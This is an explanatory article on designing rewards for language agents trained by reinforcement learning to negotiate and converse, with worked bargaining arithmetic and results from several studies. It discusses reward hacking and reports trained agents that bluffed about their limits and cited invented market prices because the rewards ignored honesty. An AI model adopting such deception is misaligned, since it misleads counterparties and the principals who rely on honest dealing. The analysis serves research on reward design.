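# Reward design for social intelligence in language agents trained with reinforcement learning

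## Basic terms for training a dialogue agent by reward

Reward design for social intelligence means deciding what to reward a language model for as it learns to negotiate, persuade or cooperate in conversation. The model learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that depends on how they turned out, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher numbers. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random, gets +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and over many attempts settles on heating the room when it is cold. That reward is easy to write down, but for a conversation, someone has to decide what counts as doing well and turn that decision into a number that a computer can produce thousands of times.

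### A bargain with $20 to divide

A small bargain makes most of the terms concrete. A buyer will pay at most $50 for a product. The product cost the seller $30, and the seller will not go below that. Each knows only their own limit. The buyer opens at $25, the seller asks for $45, the buyer goes up to $30, the seller comes down to $40, the buyer offers $35, and the seller accepts. (The $35 counter-offer comes from a sample turn in Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, who trained a buyer on real product listings.)

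A party's reservation price is the worst price it would still accept. The surplus is the gap between the two parties' reservation prices. If the buyer would pay at most $50 and the seller would accept no less than $30, the surplus is $20, and any deal in that range divides it. At $35, the buyer gets $15 of the surplus and the seller gets $5.

Now suppose the buyer is a language model in training, called the agent. The seller is its partner, which could be another model, a copy of the agent, a script or a person. The agent's principal is the shopper or company it is buying for.

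### The conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning algorithms expect a problem in the form of a decision process, which has a few standard parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything that bears on what happens next | The messages so far, the product, the buyer's $50 and the seller's $30 |
| Observation | What the agent can see of the state | The same, without the seller's $30 |
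| Action | What the agent does at its turn | One utterance, such as an offer of $35 with a reason |
| Transition | How the state changes after an action | The seller replies, and both messages join the history |
| Reward | A number for how well things went | Arrives once, when the conversation ends |
| Policy | The rule for choosing an action | The language model itself |
| Episode | One complete conversation | The six messages, from opening offer to deal |

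*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a training method for social conversation, writes the policy as π(a | o, g), the probability of utterance a given the observed dialogue o and the agent's private goal g. The observation leaves out the partner's goals, beliefs and emotions, which makes the process partially observable. The usual algorithms assume that the agent sees the whole state, so *SOTOPIA-RL* treats the dialogue history plus the agent's own goal as if it were the whole state. The seller's $30 limit is still hidden from the agent, which learns what tends to work across all the sellers who might have produced the same messages. An early low offer becomes partly a way of finding out where this seller's limit lies.

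An action can include more than free text. In Liu and colleagues' system, each turn has three parts: reasoning that the seller never sees, a sentence addressed to the seller, and a formal move (buy, sell, deal, reject or quit, with a price where one applies). A program can read what the agent has committed to from the move, without interpreting the prose.

The partner's place in this scheme is less obvious. Liu and colleagues treat the seller as part of the environment, like the physics of the thermostat's room. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who introduced *SOTOPIA*, a simulated social environment that much of this research uses, instead describe the conversation as a game among several agents, each with its own rewards. Both descriptions fit the same six messages, but the single-agent version assumes that the seller's way of replying does not change while the buyer learns. Liu and colleagues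 ensure this by using the same seller model throughout. Their software also intercepts any seller message that would go below cost, so that the buyer cannot profit from the seller's mistakes.

The agent's objective is to maximise its expected return, the average over many episodes of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The buyer speaks three times in the bargain, and only the last utterance brings a reward. If that reward is the buyer's share of the surplus, it is 15/20 = 0.75. The return counted from the $25 opening offer is then 0.9² × 0.75, or about 0.61, with γ = 0.9, and 0.75 with γ = 1. In both cases, it depends on everything that came after the offer.

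Lambert describes the standard arrangement for reinforcement learning on language models as a single step, in which the model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score. The answer has no effect on the next prompt. In a negotiation, however, an offer of $25 changes what the seller writes next.

### Imitation first, then reinforcement

Training starts from a model that already writes fluently, because a randomly initialised network would produce gibberish and earn no reward to learn from. Before reinforcement learning, the model often goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example conversations. Researchers call this behaviour cloning when the examples come from an expert agent. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play both sides of conversations in 100 scenarios, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate them. The imitation stage took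 about an hour on one processor, and the reinforcement stage took about a day on eight. Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage but started from a model its developer had already tuned to follow instructions.

A model trained by imitation learns the expert's bad habits along with the good ones. Zhou and colleagues observed that GPT-4, playing a buyer with a target price of $454, sometimes opened at exactly $454, so haggling could only raise the price above its target. Human players in the same role opened at $400. A model that imitated GPT-4 exactly would make the same mistake. Reinforcement learning can in principle remove the habit, because lower opening offers would sometimes earn more reward.

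Whether 0.75 is a good result depends on what result was expected. The algorithm therefore uses the advantage, which is the result minus a baseline. Training makes utterances with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The two algorithms that dominate this field differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value network, to predict the return from the current state. Suppose that after the seller's $40 the value network predicts 0.60, and the episode then ends at 0.75. The advantage of the $35 offer is, in the simplest version, +0.15. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. With the setting that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, use for their system SocialRL (Fudan), the objective gives no further credit for making a good utterance more likely once its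 probability has risen by 20%. (Microsoft has an unrelated system of the same name.)

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the value network. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a variant of PPO for mathematical reasoning that needs less memory. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the average of the group serves as the baseline. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual formula:

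advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the buyer plays the bargain four times. Three attempts end in deals at $35, $40 and $45, and in the fourth the seller walks away. The rewards are 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.28. The advantages are therefore +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then discourages what the buyer said in reaching the $45 deal, even though that deal left the buyer $5 better off than no deal.

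The same result can also have a positive or negative advantage depending on the other attempts in its group. If the other three attempts had all closed at $32, the $35 deal would have had an advantage of −1.73. If all four had closed at $35, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the estimate depends on the size of the group, the diversity of its rewards, and even the programmer's choice of convention for the standard deviation.

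Yu and colleagues use GRPO with 16 attempts per prompt, each a single utterance rather than a whole conversation. Wang and colleagues chose PPO for SocialRL (Fudan) because they consider a group average a noisy baseline for long dialogues. Training with either algorithm commonly includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which helps keep the language intelligible as the reward rises.

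### Why conversation is harder to reward than mathematics or code

A misleading claim may help a negotiator secure a better outcome, as Yu and colleagues point out, whereas a false step in mathematics usually ruins the answer. Suppose the buyer's last message had falsely said that a nearby shop sells the same product for $33, and the seller had matched that price. The buyer's share of the surplus would have risen from 0.75 to 0.85, and the lie would have increased a reward computed from the price. The difference from mathematics is one of degree, because rewarding only checkable final answers also encourages models to guess and then fabricate the reasoning, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

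Timing is another difficulty. A buyer's friendly question about why the seller is getting rid of the product earns no reward by itself. If it reveals that the seller is moving house on Friday, it may be the buyer's most valuable message, but its value appears only some messages later, and only if the buyer uses the information.

Success is also harder to define in a negotiation than in coding, where passing the tests is usually enough. A buyer who gets a price of $35 but leaves the seller furious has done well on price and badly on the relationship. Whether that tradeoff was worth making depends on whether the principal will deal with this seller again.

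The quality of an utterance depends on how the other party reacts, whereas the validity of a proof does not depend on who reads it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of asking a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call. An appeal to good manners may work best with a partner who values conformity, while a caring partner may respond better to hearing how the texting makes the speaker feel.

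These difficulties are greater for some tasks than for others. Bargaining over a price ends in a number that a program can read, and Liu and colleagues' whole method relies on this. In another SOTOPIA scenario, two friends are camping on a freezing night with one blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. That conversation doesn't produce a number, so a person or a model has to judge how it went.

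### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Any reward the designer chooses will be a proxy reward, a measurable quantity used in training in place of what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without achieving what it was meant to measure. In a well-known case, an agent steering a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning two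 rooms has a higher true reward. If it rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that simply picks which rooms to clean cannot raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

The bargain has the same structure. Suppose the principal wants a good price without false claims, but the proxy measures only the price. An honest policy that settles at $36 scores 0.70 and a lying one that settles at $33 scores 0.85, even though the principal would prefer the honest one.

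Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. This worst-case result shows that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, but it leaves open whether training will produce that change. Still, it is a reason not to expect a perfect proxy. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues makes the related point that human ratings, AI judges and programmatic checkers all compress what people want into a simpler signal, so replacing one with another changes the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

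### What "social intelligence" covers here

Wang and colleagues, introducing SocialRL (Fudan), define social intelligence as the ability to understand social dynamics, recognise others' intentions and adjust one's responses over an extended conversation. This definition is broad and close to everyday usage, but researchers train and measure something much narrower. In this literature, "social intelligence" mostly means skill at reaching an assigned goal in a short, role-played conversation between two parties. In the SOTOPIA experiments, two characters with written profiles and private goals exchange text in strict alternation for at most 20 turns, and the main score is how far each achieved its goal. Each episode is independent, so a character who breaks a promise faces no consequences in later ones.

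Yu and colleagues sort the tasks into four types. The examples below come from scenarios in their work and in SOTOPIA:

- Negotiation: one person lists an antique chair at $100 and hopes to get $90, while the other hopes to pay $80.
- Persuasion: someone wants a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call.
- Collaboration: two people at a party try to work out which friend they have in common.
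- Accommodation: a long-standing member of a support group helps a newcomer with social anxiety without overwhelming them.

The types overlap (the blanket scenario involves some persuasion and some negotiation), but they call for different rewards. The negotiation ends in a price. In the party scenario, both people succeed or fail together. For the newcomer at the support group, success depends largely on how the other person feels afterwards.

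### The order of the decisions

Someone who wants to train the $50 buyer faces a series of choices, and the early ones constrain the later ones:

1. Compute the outcome from the agreement, as with the 0.75 above, or have a judge score the conversation.
2. Divide the credit for that outcome among the buyer's three utterances, or give all three the same amount.
3. Decide whose payoff counts: the buyer's $15 alone, or the seller's $5 as well.
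4. Choose the seller that the agent will practise against.
5. Look for behaviour that the reward should not have paid for, such as the invented shop with the $33 price.
6. Check that a higher score reflects better bargaining, and not a quirk of the judge or of that one seller.
7. Test whether the skill carries over to products, partners and kinds of conversation that were absent from training.

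## Computing the reward from the agreement reached

A program given both parties' price limits can compute a reward from the agreed price without interpreting the conversation. The calculation takes very little compute and gives the same result every time. The designer still has to decide what reward to give a failed negotiation and how heavily to penalize a bad deal, and research groups made different choices in 2026.

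### The surplus share

The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained earns its share of the surplus. If B is the buyer's limit, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

For the $50 buyer and the $30 seller, the $35 deal earns a reward of 0.75. A deal at $30 would earn 1, and a deal at $50 would earn 0. The reward is also 0 if someone quits or the six rounds run out without a deal. If the buyer offers more than its limit or breaks the required message format, the episode stops immediately with a reward of −1.

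Under the formula alone, paying $51 would give a reward of (50 − 51)/20 = −0.05. That is hardly worse than walking away, so training would do little to discourage it. The flat penalty for offering $51 is as large as the reward for the best possible deal.

Dividing by the surplus keeps this penalty comparable in size to the reward for a good deal. If the reward were the saving in dollars, a good deal on an artificial Christmas tree listed at $469.99 in the dataset might earn 100 or more, and losing a single point for overspending would be trivial. The GRPO formula removes differences of scale between products by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Savings of $15, $10, $5 and $0 therefore produce the same advantages as shares of 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0. But the formula can't correct the ratio between a saving and a penalty within one group.

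In some of the training scenarios, no good deal exists. Suppose the seller's cost is $60 and the buyer's limit is still $50. A deal at $60, the lowest price the seller could accept, earns the buyer (50 − 60)/10 = −1. A deal at $65 would earn −1.5, but Liu and colleagues clip all rewards to between −1 and 1, so it also earns −1. They describe the formula as giving a directional penalty in these cases, but every deal the seller could accept earns exactly −1, so the buyer gets no signal that $60 is less bad than $65. This does little harm, because the buyer should leave, and leaving earns 0.

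The formula needs the seller's cost, which the designer sets in a simulation. A company that wanted to train its purchasing agent on real negotiations would rarely know what its suppliers would have accepted, so it would usually have to estimate that or use a different formula.

### What the buyer learned

Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 802 Amazon products and kept another 128 for testing. Each of the 60 training iterations covered 64 products with eight attempts at each, for a total of about 30,000 negotiations. They removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

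Before training, the buyer tended to open very close to its limit. Over the first 12 iterations, its opening offers fell sharply because cheaper deals earned a higher reward. Between iterations 12 and 20, its offers were so low that sellers kept refusing. The deal rate reached its lowest point, and the average reward stalled because the zero rewards from failed negotiations offset a few excellent deals. From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer opened a little higher and the deal rate recovered. After that, its opening offers fell again, but the deal rate held at about 90%.

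Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. As evidence, they compare two conversations about the same bottle of cologne. It was listed at $70, the buyer's limit was $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer revealed that its maximum was $56 and paid that, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25, then made a final offer of $30. The seller accepted, for a reward of 0.79.

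The trained buyer's arguments were fairly thin. It said that its budget was tight and that $25 was fair. A buyer that made the same three offers with hardly any explanation might have done about as well. The deal rate and the transcripts don't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the offers, so "persuasion" is a plausible but undemonstrated interpretation of the last phase.

The improvement in price is much clearer. The table gives results on the 128 held-out products, with four negotiations for each.

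| Buyer | Reward | Deals reached | Share of surplus when a deal was reached | Offers above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.839 | 0.1% |
| gpt-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.438 | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 0.370 | 0.2% |
| The same 30B model, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 0.239 | 10.4% |

OpenAI's gpt-5.4 was the strongest model without special training. It reached deals as often as the trained buyer, so their results differed only because of price. In the $50 bargain, a share of 0.839 means paying about $33, and a share of 0.438 means about $41.

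The comparison gives the trained buyer an advantage, because it had trained thousands of times against the seller model used in the test, while gpt-5.4 had only its instructions. The trained buyer also came out ahead against an unfamiliar seller, though by less. Still, the result shows that a reward computed only from prices and limits can raise a model's performance from near zero to well above that of much larger models.

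### Six games, one scale

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to negotiations about things other than price. Its system, SocialRL (Microsoft), trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on six games. Every reward comes at the end of the episode and lies between 0 and 1.

Two of the games are about price. In Marketplace, the buyer earns its share of the surplus, as under Liu and colleagues' rule, but the reward never goes below 0, so a buyer with a $50 limit who pays $55 earns the same as one who walks away. In Craigslist, the buyer's reward rises from 0 at the listing price to 1 at the buyer's target price. With a listing price of $275 and a target of $209, a deal at $242 earns 0.5, and a deal below $209 still earns 1. This rule doesn't require knowing the seller's true limit, which makes it easier to apply to real listings.

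In Calendar, the agent arranges a meeting for its principal, who prefers some times to others. The reward is based on where the chosen slot's value falls between the values of the worst and best slots free on both calendars. Suppose the principal values the three shared slots at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Booking the 0.6 slot earns (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.57.

In the other three games, players negotiate several issues at once. In Deal-or-No-Deal, two players divide a pool of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, scaled so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to them. In CaSiNo, two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each camper privately ranks the three supplies, and a package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its rank, so the maximum score is 36. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter agree on salary, weekly holiday,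 position, workplace and company, which allow about 10,000 possible contracts.

A raw score means less in these games, because the amount an agent can reasonably get depends on how much the two sides' preferences conflict. If both campers rank food first, water second and firewood third, one can gain points only if the other loses them, and a fair division gives each 18. If one camper's ranking is the reverse of the other's, both can do better than 18 by trading food for firewood.

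Hua and colleagues handle this by computing a reference point for each scenario. In the two division games, a program lists every possible division and keeps those that satisfy two conditions. The division must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other division would make one player better off without making the other worse off. It must also be envy-free, meaning that neither player would prefer the other's bundle. The reference point m is the highest score the agent could get in any of the remaining divisions, as a fraction of the maximum. (If no division meets both conditions, the program takes the Pareto-optimal one with the least envy.)

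In CaSiNo, m is 18/36 = 0.5 when both campers rank the items identically. When their rankings are opposite, the agent's best fair result is all the food and two of the three water packages. This gives the agent 23 points and the other camper 19, so m is about 0.64. In Job Interview, the reference is the contract that makes the worse-off side as well off as possible.

The reward then compares the agent's own score z, also as a fraction of the maximum, with m:

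r = [σ((z − m)/T) − σ(−m/T)] / [σ((1 − m)/T) − σ(−m/T)]

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and T = 0.2 sets how steep it is. The subtractions and the division make a score of 0 earn 0 and a score of 1 earn 1. The curve is steepest at z = m.

If the agent scores 0.6 in a scenario where the reference is 0.5, the result is good, and the reward is (0.622 − 0.076)/(0.924 − 0.076), or about 0.64. If the reference is 0.8, the same score is a poor result, and the reward is (0.269 − 0.018)/(0.731 − 0.018), or about 0.35.

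The curve changes which risks are worth taking, although, as Hua and colleagues point out, it never changes which of two outcomes in a scenario earns more. Suppose the reference is 0.8, and the agent can either accept an offer worth 0.4 or hold out, with an even chance of getting 0.8 or running out of time and getting nothing. The two options have the same average raw score, but after rescaling, accepting earns 0.14 and holding out earns 0.34 on average. Above the reference point, the effect reverses. With a reference of 0.5, a certain 0.7 earns 0.77, while an even chance of 0.4 or 1.0 earns 0.68 on average. The rule therefore encourages an agent to take risks to reach a fair result and to avoid them once it has one.

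Hua and colleagues trained a separate model for each game. The table shows each model's score before and after training, along with the score of GPT-5.5, the strongest OpenAI model in the comparison.

| Game | What the reward measures | Untrained 4B | Trained 4B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Buyer's share of the surplus | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.985 |
| Craigslist | Price, between listing and target | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.746 |
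| Calendar | Slot, between worst and best | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.702 |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | Items won, against a fair reference | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | Supplies won, against a fair reference | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.559 |
| Job Interview | Contract value, against a balanced contract | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| Average | | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.708 |

The trained models' average is level with GPT-5.1 (0.619) and GPT-5.2 (0.613), which is impressive for models of this size, but GPT-5.5 beats the trained models in every game except Job Interview. Most of the improvement from training came in Marketplace and Craigslist, while results on CaSiNo barely changed.

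### How the agents' concessions changed

In the two price games, the outcome reward was not enough by itself. An outcome reward can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes, and Hua and colleagues found that their small model almost never opened with a low offer in Craigslist. With no successful examples to build on, reinforcement learning directly from the base model failed, so they first trained the model to imitate example negotiations and then used PPO. Liu and colleagues' larger model discovered low openings without this help.

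Imitation raised the share of games in which the Craigslist buyer opened below its own target from 3% to 71%, and reinforcement learning with PPO then raised it to 78%. Reinforcement learning mainly slowed the buyer's later concessions. On a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the listing price, the average second offer was +0.35 before training, −0.30 after imitation and −0.73 after PPO.

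Training also made the models reveal less private information. In Marketplace, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its limit or its budget, and its first offer averaged 96% of that limit. After training, almost none did, and the average first offer was 36% of the limit.

In the games with several issues, the trained agents held firm on the issues they valued most. The CaSiNo agent insisted on a minimum of its most valued supply and gave way on the least valued one. Over-conceding fell from 17.3% of games to 13.6%. In a version trained only by imitation, it rose to 29.4%, perhaps because the examples were agreeable in tone and the model learned that tone more readily than the judgement behind it. In Job Interview, the worker secured its first-choice workplace in about 70% of agreements, up from 39%.

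### Why closing a deal should earn nothing extra

A bonus for reaching agreement discourages a negotiator from refusing every deal, but it also trains the negotiator to give in. Suppose the designer adds 0.5 for any deal in the $50 bargain. The seller has just offered $45, which is worth 0.25 to the buyer. The buyer can accept, or hold out for $35, worth 0.75, and risk losing the deal. Without the bonus, holding out is the better choice if it works more than one time in three. With the bonus, accepting earns 0.75 and a successful hold-out earns 1.25, so holding out has to work more than 60% of the time. Under the Marketplace rule, where a terrible price earns 0, the bonus would also make paying $60 more rewarding than walking away.

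The Calendar results show how much behaviour can depend on this. Hua and colleagues had no detailed figures for the untrained model in that game, so they used the Marketplace-trained model as a stand-in for the agent before Calendar training. It scheduled a meeting in 92% of games but got the principal's best available slot in only 16%. After training on the Calendar reward, the agent scheduled a meeting in 74% of games and got the best slot in 38%. The share of games that earned nothing fell from 63% to 35%.

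If the games that earned nothing include those without a meeting, as the reward rule implies, those figures also show that meetings in the principal's worst slot fell from 55% of games to 9%, while games with no meeting rose from 8% to 26%. The rule gives both outcomes a reward of 0, but a principal who badly needs to see the other person would much rather have the inconvenient meeting.

Adding a bonus to the reward for every deal is arithmetically the same as lowering the reward for no deal, so the designer has to decide what no deal is worth to the principal. In a price bargain, the reservation price sets that value. A buyer whose true limit is $50 is indifferent between paying $50 and going without, so both outcomes should get the same reward. Calendar has no equivalent of a reservation price, and its reward of zero for no deal is only a convention. A designer building a real scheduling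 agent would have to ask the principal which slots are worse than not meeting.

### Penalties for irrational deals

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, show what can happen when a reward fails to separate a sensible refusal from a losing deal. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to play both buyer and seller. About 35% of their scenarios allowed no mutually beneficial deal. The models first imitated negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had played against itself, and then trained with GRPO against GPT-4.1. The reward had four parts:

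R = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

The first two parts measure how many of the agent's messages contain a valid command and how many of those commands run. They give the model something to learn from early on, when it rarely completes a negotiation. The consistency part falls if the agent accepts a worse deal than one it has already rejected, or proposes terms worse than those its partner has already refused. Each part lies between 0 and 1, so the maximum is 2.5.

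A deal that loses money earns a surplus share of 0, the same as walking away. A seller whose cost is $60 can therefore sell to the $50 buyer for $50 and get the same reward as if it had left. In scenarios with no good deal, the 8B seller made losing deals against GPT-4.1 in 4.0% of cases before training, 0.5% after imitation, and 4.0% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it had not trained with, it made losing deals in 6.5% of cases after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout, so a more capable model may be less affected by the reward's failure to penalize losing deals.

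Reinforcement learning also undid most of the gains in price. The models' share of the surplus had roughly doubled with imitation, then fell back to about where it started. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the same zero reward for leaving without a deal, which leads training to favour closing because a deal can earn something.

The explanation fits the 14B seller, which earned more by closing more deals on worse terms. Imitation had made it so selective that its deal rate against GPT-4.1 dropped from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to 99.0%, and the seller kept 40.2% of the surplus in the deals it closed, which averages to about 40% per negotiation. After imitation, that average can't have been above about 34%, even if the seller had kept 68% of the surplus in every deal, the highest seller share reported for any price band.

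The 8B buyer's result is harder to explain. Bergemann and colleagues report that it closed about 70% of feasible deals against GPT-4.1 both before and after reinforcement learning, but its share fell from 40.8% to 20.4%, and its average payoff halved. Liu and colleagues' buyer also earned 0 for leaving and a positive reward for any deal below its limit, yet it got 84% of the surplus. The zero reward for leaving is therefore probably only part of the explanation. The two projects also differ in model size, opponent and the other terms in the reward, any of which might have contributed.

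Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for losing deals. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that this would make lost deals less common, since their −1 penalty eliminated nearly all offers above the limit within a few iterations. It's less clear that the penalty would restore the lost surplus.

### Searching among several buyers

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), much the same team, instead trained a seller who talks to three buyers in separate, private conversations. The seller can send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer. One buyer's budget is always low, one's medium and one's high, but the seller doesn't know which is which. All three open with similarly low offers, so the first messages reveal little about their budgets.

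The reward for a deal is (P − C)/(L − C), capped at 1, where L is the public list price. Failing to reach a deal earns 0. Offering or accepting a price below cost earns −1, as does breaking the message format or writing to a buyer who is no longer available.

The choice of denominator gives the seller an incentive to find the richest buyer, even though no part of the reward explicitly requires it. Suppose the $30 product has a list price of $65, and the three buyers' limits are $33, $50 and $70. Selling to the first buyer at $33 takes all the surplus available from that buyer, so under a surplus-share rule the seller would earn the full reward of 1 and have no reason to look further. With the denominator based on the list price, the same sale earns 3/35, or about 0.09. Selling to the second buyer at $50 earns 0.57, and selling to the third at $65 earns 1.

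The seller learned in stages. Over the first 12 training steps, it stopped selling below cost, which it had at first done or tried to do in about a quarter of episodes. Until about step 30, it concentrated on closing deals with whichever buyer was closest to agreeing, and contacted slightly fewer buyers. After that, it started to hold out for higher prices and identify the buyer with the most to spend.

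On held-out products, the trained seller made 99.5% of its deals with the highest-budget buyer, and its average reward was 0.580. The best untrained model, gpt-5.1 with high reasoning, earned 0.123. It contacted an average of 2.94 of the 3 buyers, but only 38% of its deals were with the highest-budget one, little better than picking at random. The trained seller contacted fewer buyers and made better use of their replies. In one negotiation over a $34.99 stroller caddy, it quoted the list price to all three buyers and sold to one whose offers rose from $10.45 to $32.50.

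The four projects' rules for bad outcomes are easiest to compare side by side.

| Reward | No deal | Deal worse than no deal | Invalid message or command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, one seller | 0 | −1 | −1, episode ends |
| Hua and colleagues, Marketplace | 0 | 0 | Agent may try again |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Surplus part is 0 | Surplus part is 0 | Lower score on the protocol parts |
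| Liu and colleagues, several buyers | 0 | −1 | −1 |

After training, the models in the two projects that gave a −1 for irrational deals made almost no such deals. On held-out products, the buyer facing a single seller went over its limit 0.1% of the time, and the seller facing multiple buyers never went below cost. A flat penalty for malformed messages is simpler than Bergemann and colleagues' separate protocol scores, but it may work only for a model that already gets the format right fairly often. A model that always failed would get −1 on every attempt and learn nothing from comparing them.

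### What the final terms leave out

A reward computed from the agreement is the same whether or not the agent told the truth, as in the earlier example of the invented shop. When the trained cologne buyer offered $30, it said "I can go no higher", although its limit was $56. In the stroller caddy negotiation, the seller told a buyer that it could not go below $34.99, although its cost was $18.75, and later sold the caddy for $32.50. Many people regard bluffing about one's limit as an ordinary part of haggling, but the reward does not separate it from worse inventions. Hua and colleagues' Craigslist buyer also learned to cite made-up market prices.

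The reward also leaves out the relationship between the parties, so a buyer who pays $35 earns 0.75 whether they leave the seller furious or part on good terms.

Some of these formulas use the partner's payoff but do not reward the agent for increasing it. In the CaSiNo scenario with opposite rankings, the agent can reach 23 points by taking all the food and two water packages, which leaves the other camper with 19, or by taking two food packages, one water package and all the firewood, which leaves the other camper with 11. Its reward is about 0.56 in both cases. The reference point comes from a fair division, but the agent can earn more by departing from that division. If it takes all the food and all the water, its reward rises to about 0.73, and the other camper, left with three packages of firewood, gets 15 points instead of 19.

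## Scoring open-ended conversations with a language-model judge

When no formula can turn the result of a conversation into a reward, the usual substitute is a judge, a language model prompted to score the conversation. If two friends argue over a blanket, a program could record who ended up with it, but not whether the compromise was fair or whether one friend still resents it the next morning. A judge could also score the price in the $50 bargain, but a program already has that price, so the judge's score would only add noise.

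### Scenarios with private goals

Zhou and colleagues built each SOTOPIA task from two characters, a scenario that both know about, and a private goal for each. In the blanket scenario, both friends know how cold the night is, but neither can see the other's goal.

In Zhou and colleagues' sample conversation, Mia asks William for the blanket, and he replies that he needs it more. She suggests sharing it, since that could keep them both warmer. He says he isn't comfortable being that close to her, so she puts on more clothes and moves away from him. In the judge's assessment, Mia did not achieve her goal and the relationship seems to be worse.

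The environment has 40 characters, each with an occupation, personality traits, values and a secret. How much two characters know about each other depends on their relationship. Friends see each other's whole profile except the secret, while strangers see none of it. At each turn, a character can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave.

GPT-4 drafted the 90 scenarios, and Zhou and colleagues checked and edited them. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks. They selected 20 tasks that were especially difficult for GPT-4 by comparing a pessimistic estimate of its score on each task with an optimistic estimate of what any model could score. On these 20 tasks, people talking to GPT-4 averaged 5.95 out of 10 for achieving their goals, and GPT-4 averaged 4.85. Later papers report separate results on a hard set of 14 scenarios.

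### Seven scores for each character

At the end of an episode, the judge scores each character on seven dimensions. The last column of the table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings when models played the characters. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses | Correlation with people |
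|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost materially | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or worsened | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and in character | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and important | 0.33 |
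| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke laws or norms | 0.33 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave away something private | 0.22 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven dimensions. Because two of them can only lower the score, the highest possible average is 40/7, or about 5.7, so an average of 3.8 is better than it looks.

Goal completion is the natural choice for a training reward because it is what the character is trying to achieve and what the judge scores most reliably. Even on goal completion, though, the human raters agreed with one another only moderately, and when GPT-4 disagreed with their average, it more often scored too high than too low.

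### Imitating the conversations the judge preferred

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the judge's goal score to select training data. For each round of training, GPT-4 wrote 100 new tasks, played both characters in ten conversations per task, and rated how well each character had achieved its goal. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, learned to imitate the highly rated conversations. In the second stage, called self-reinforcement, the trained model played both characters, GPT-4 rated the results, and the model trained on its own highly rated conversations.

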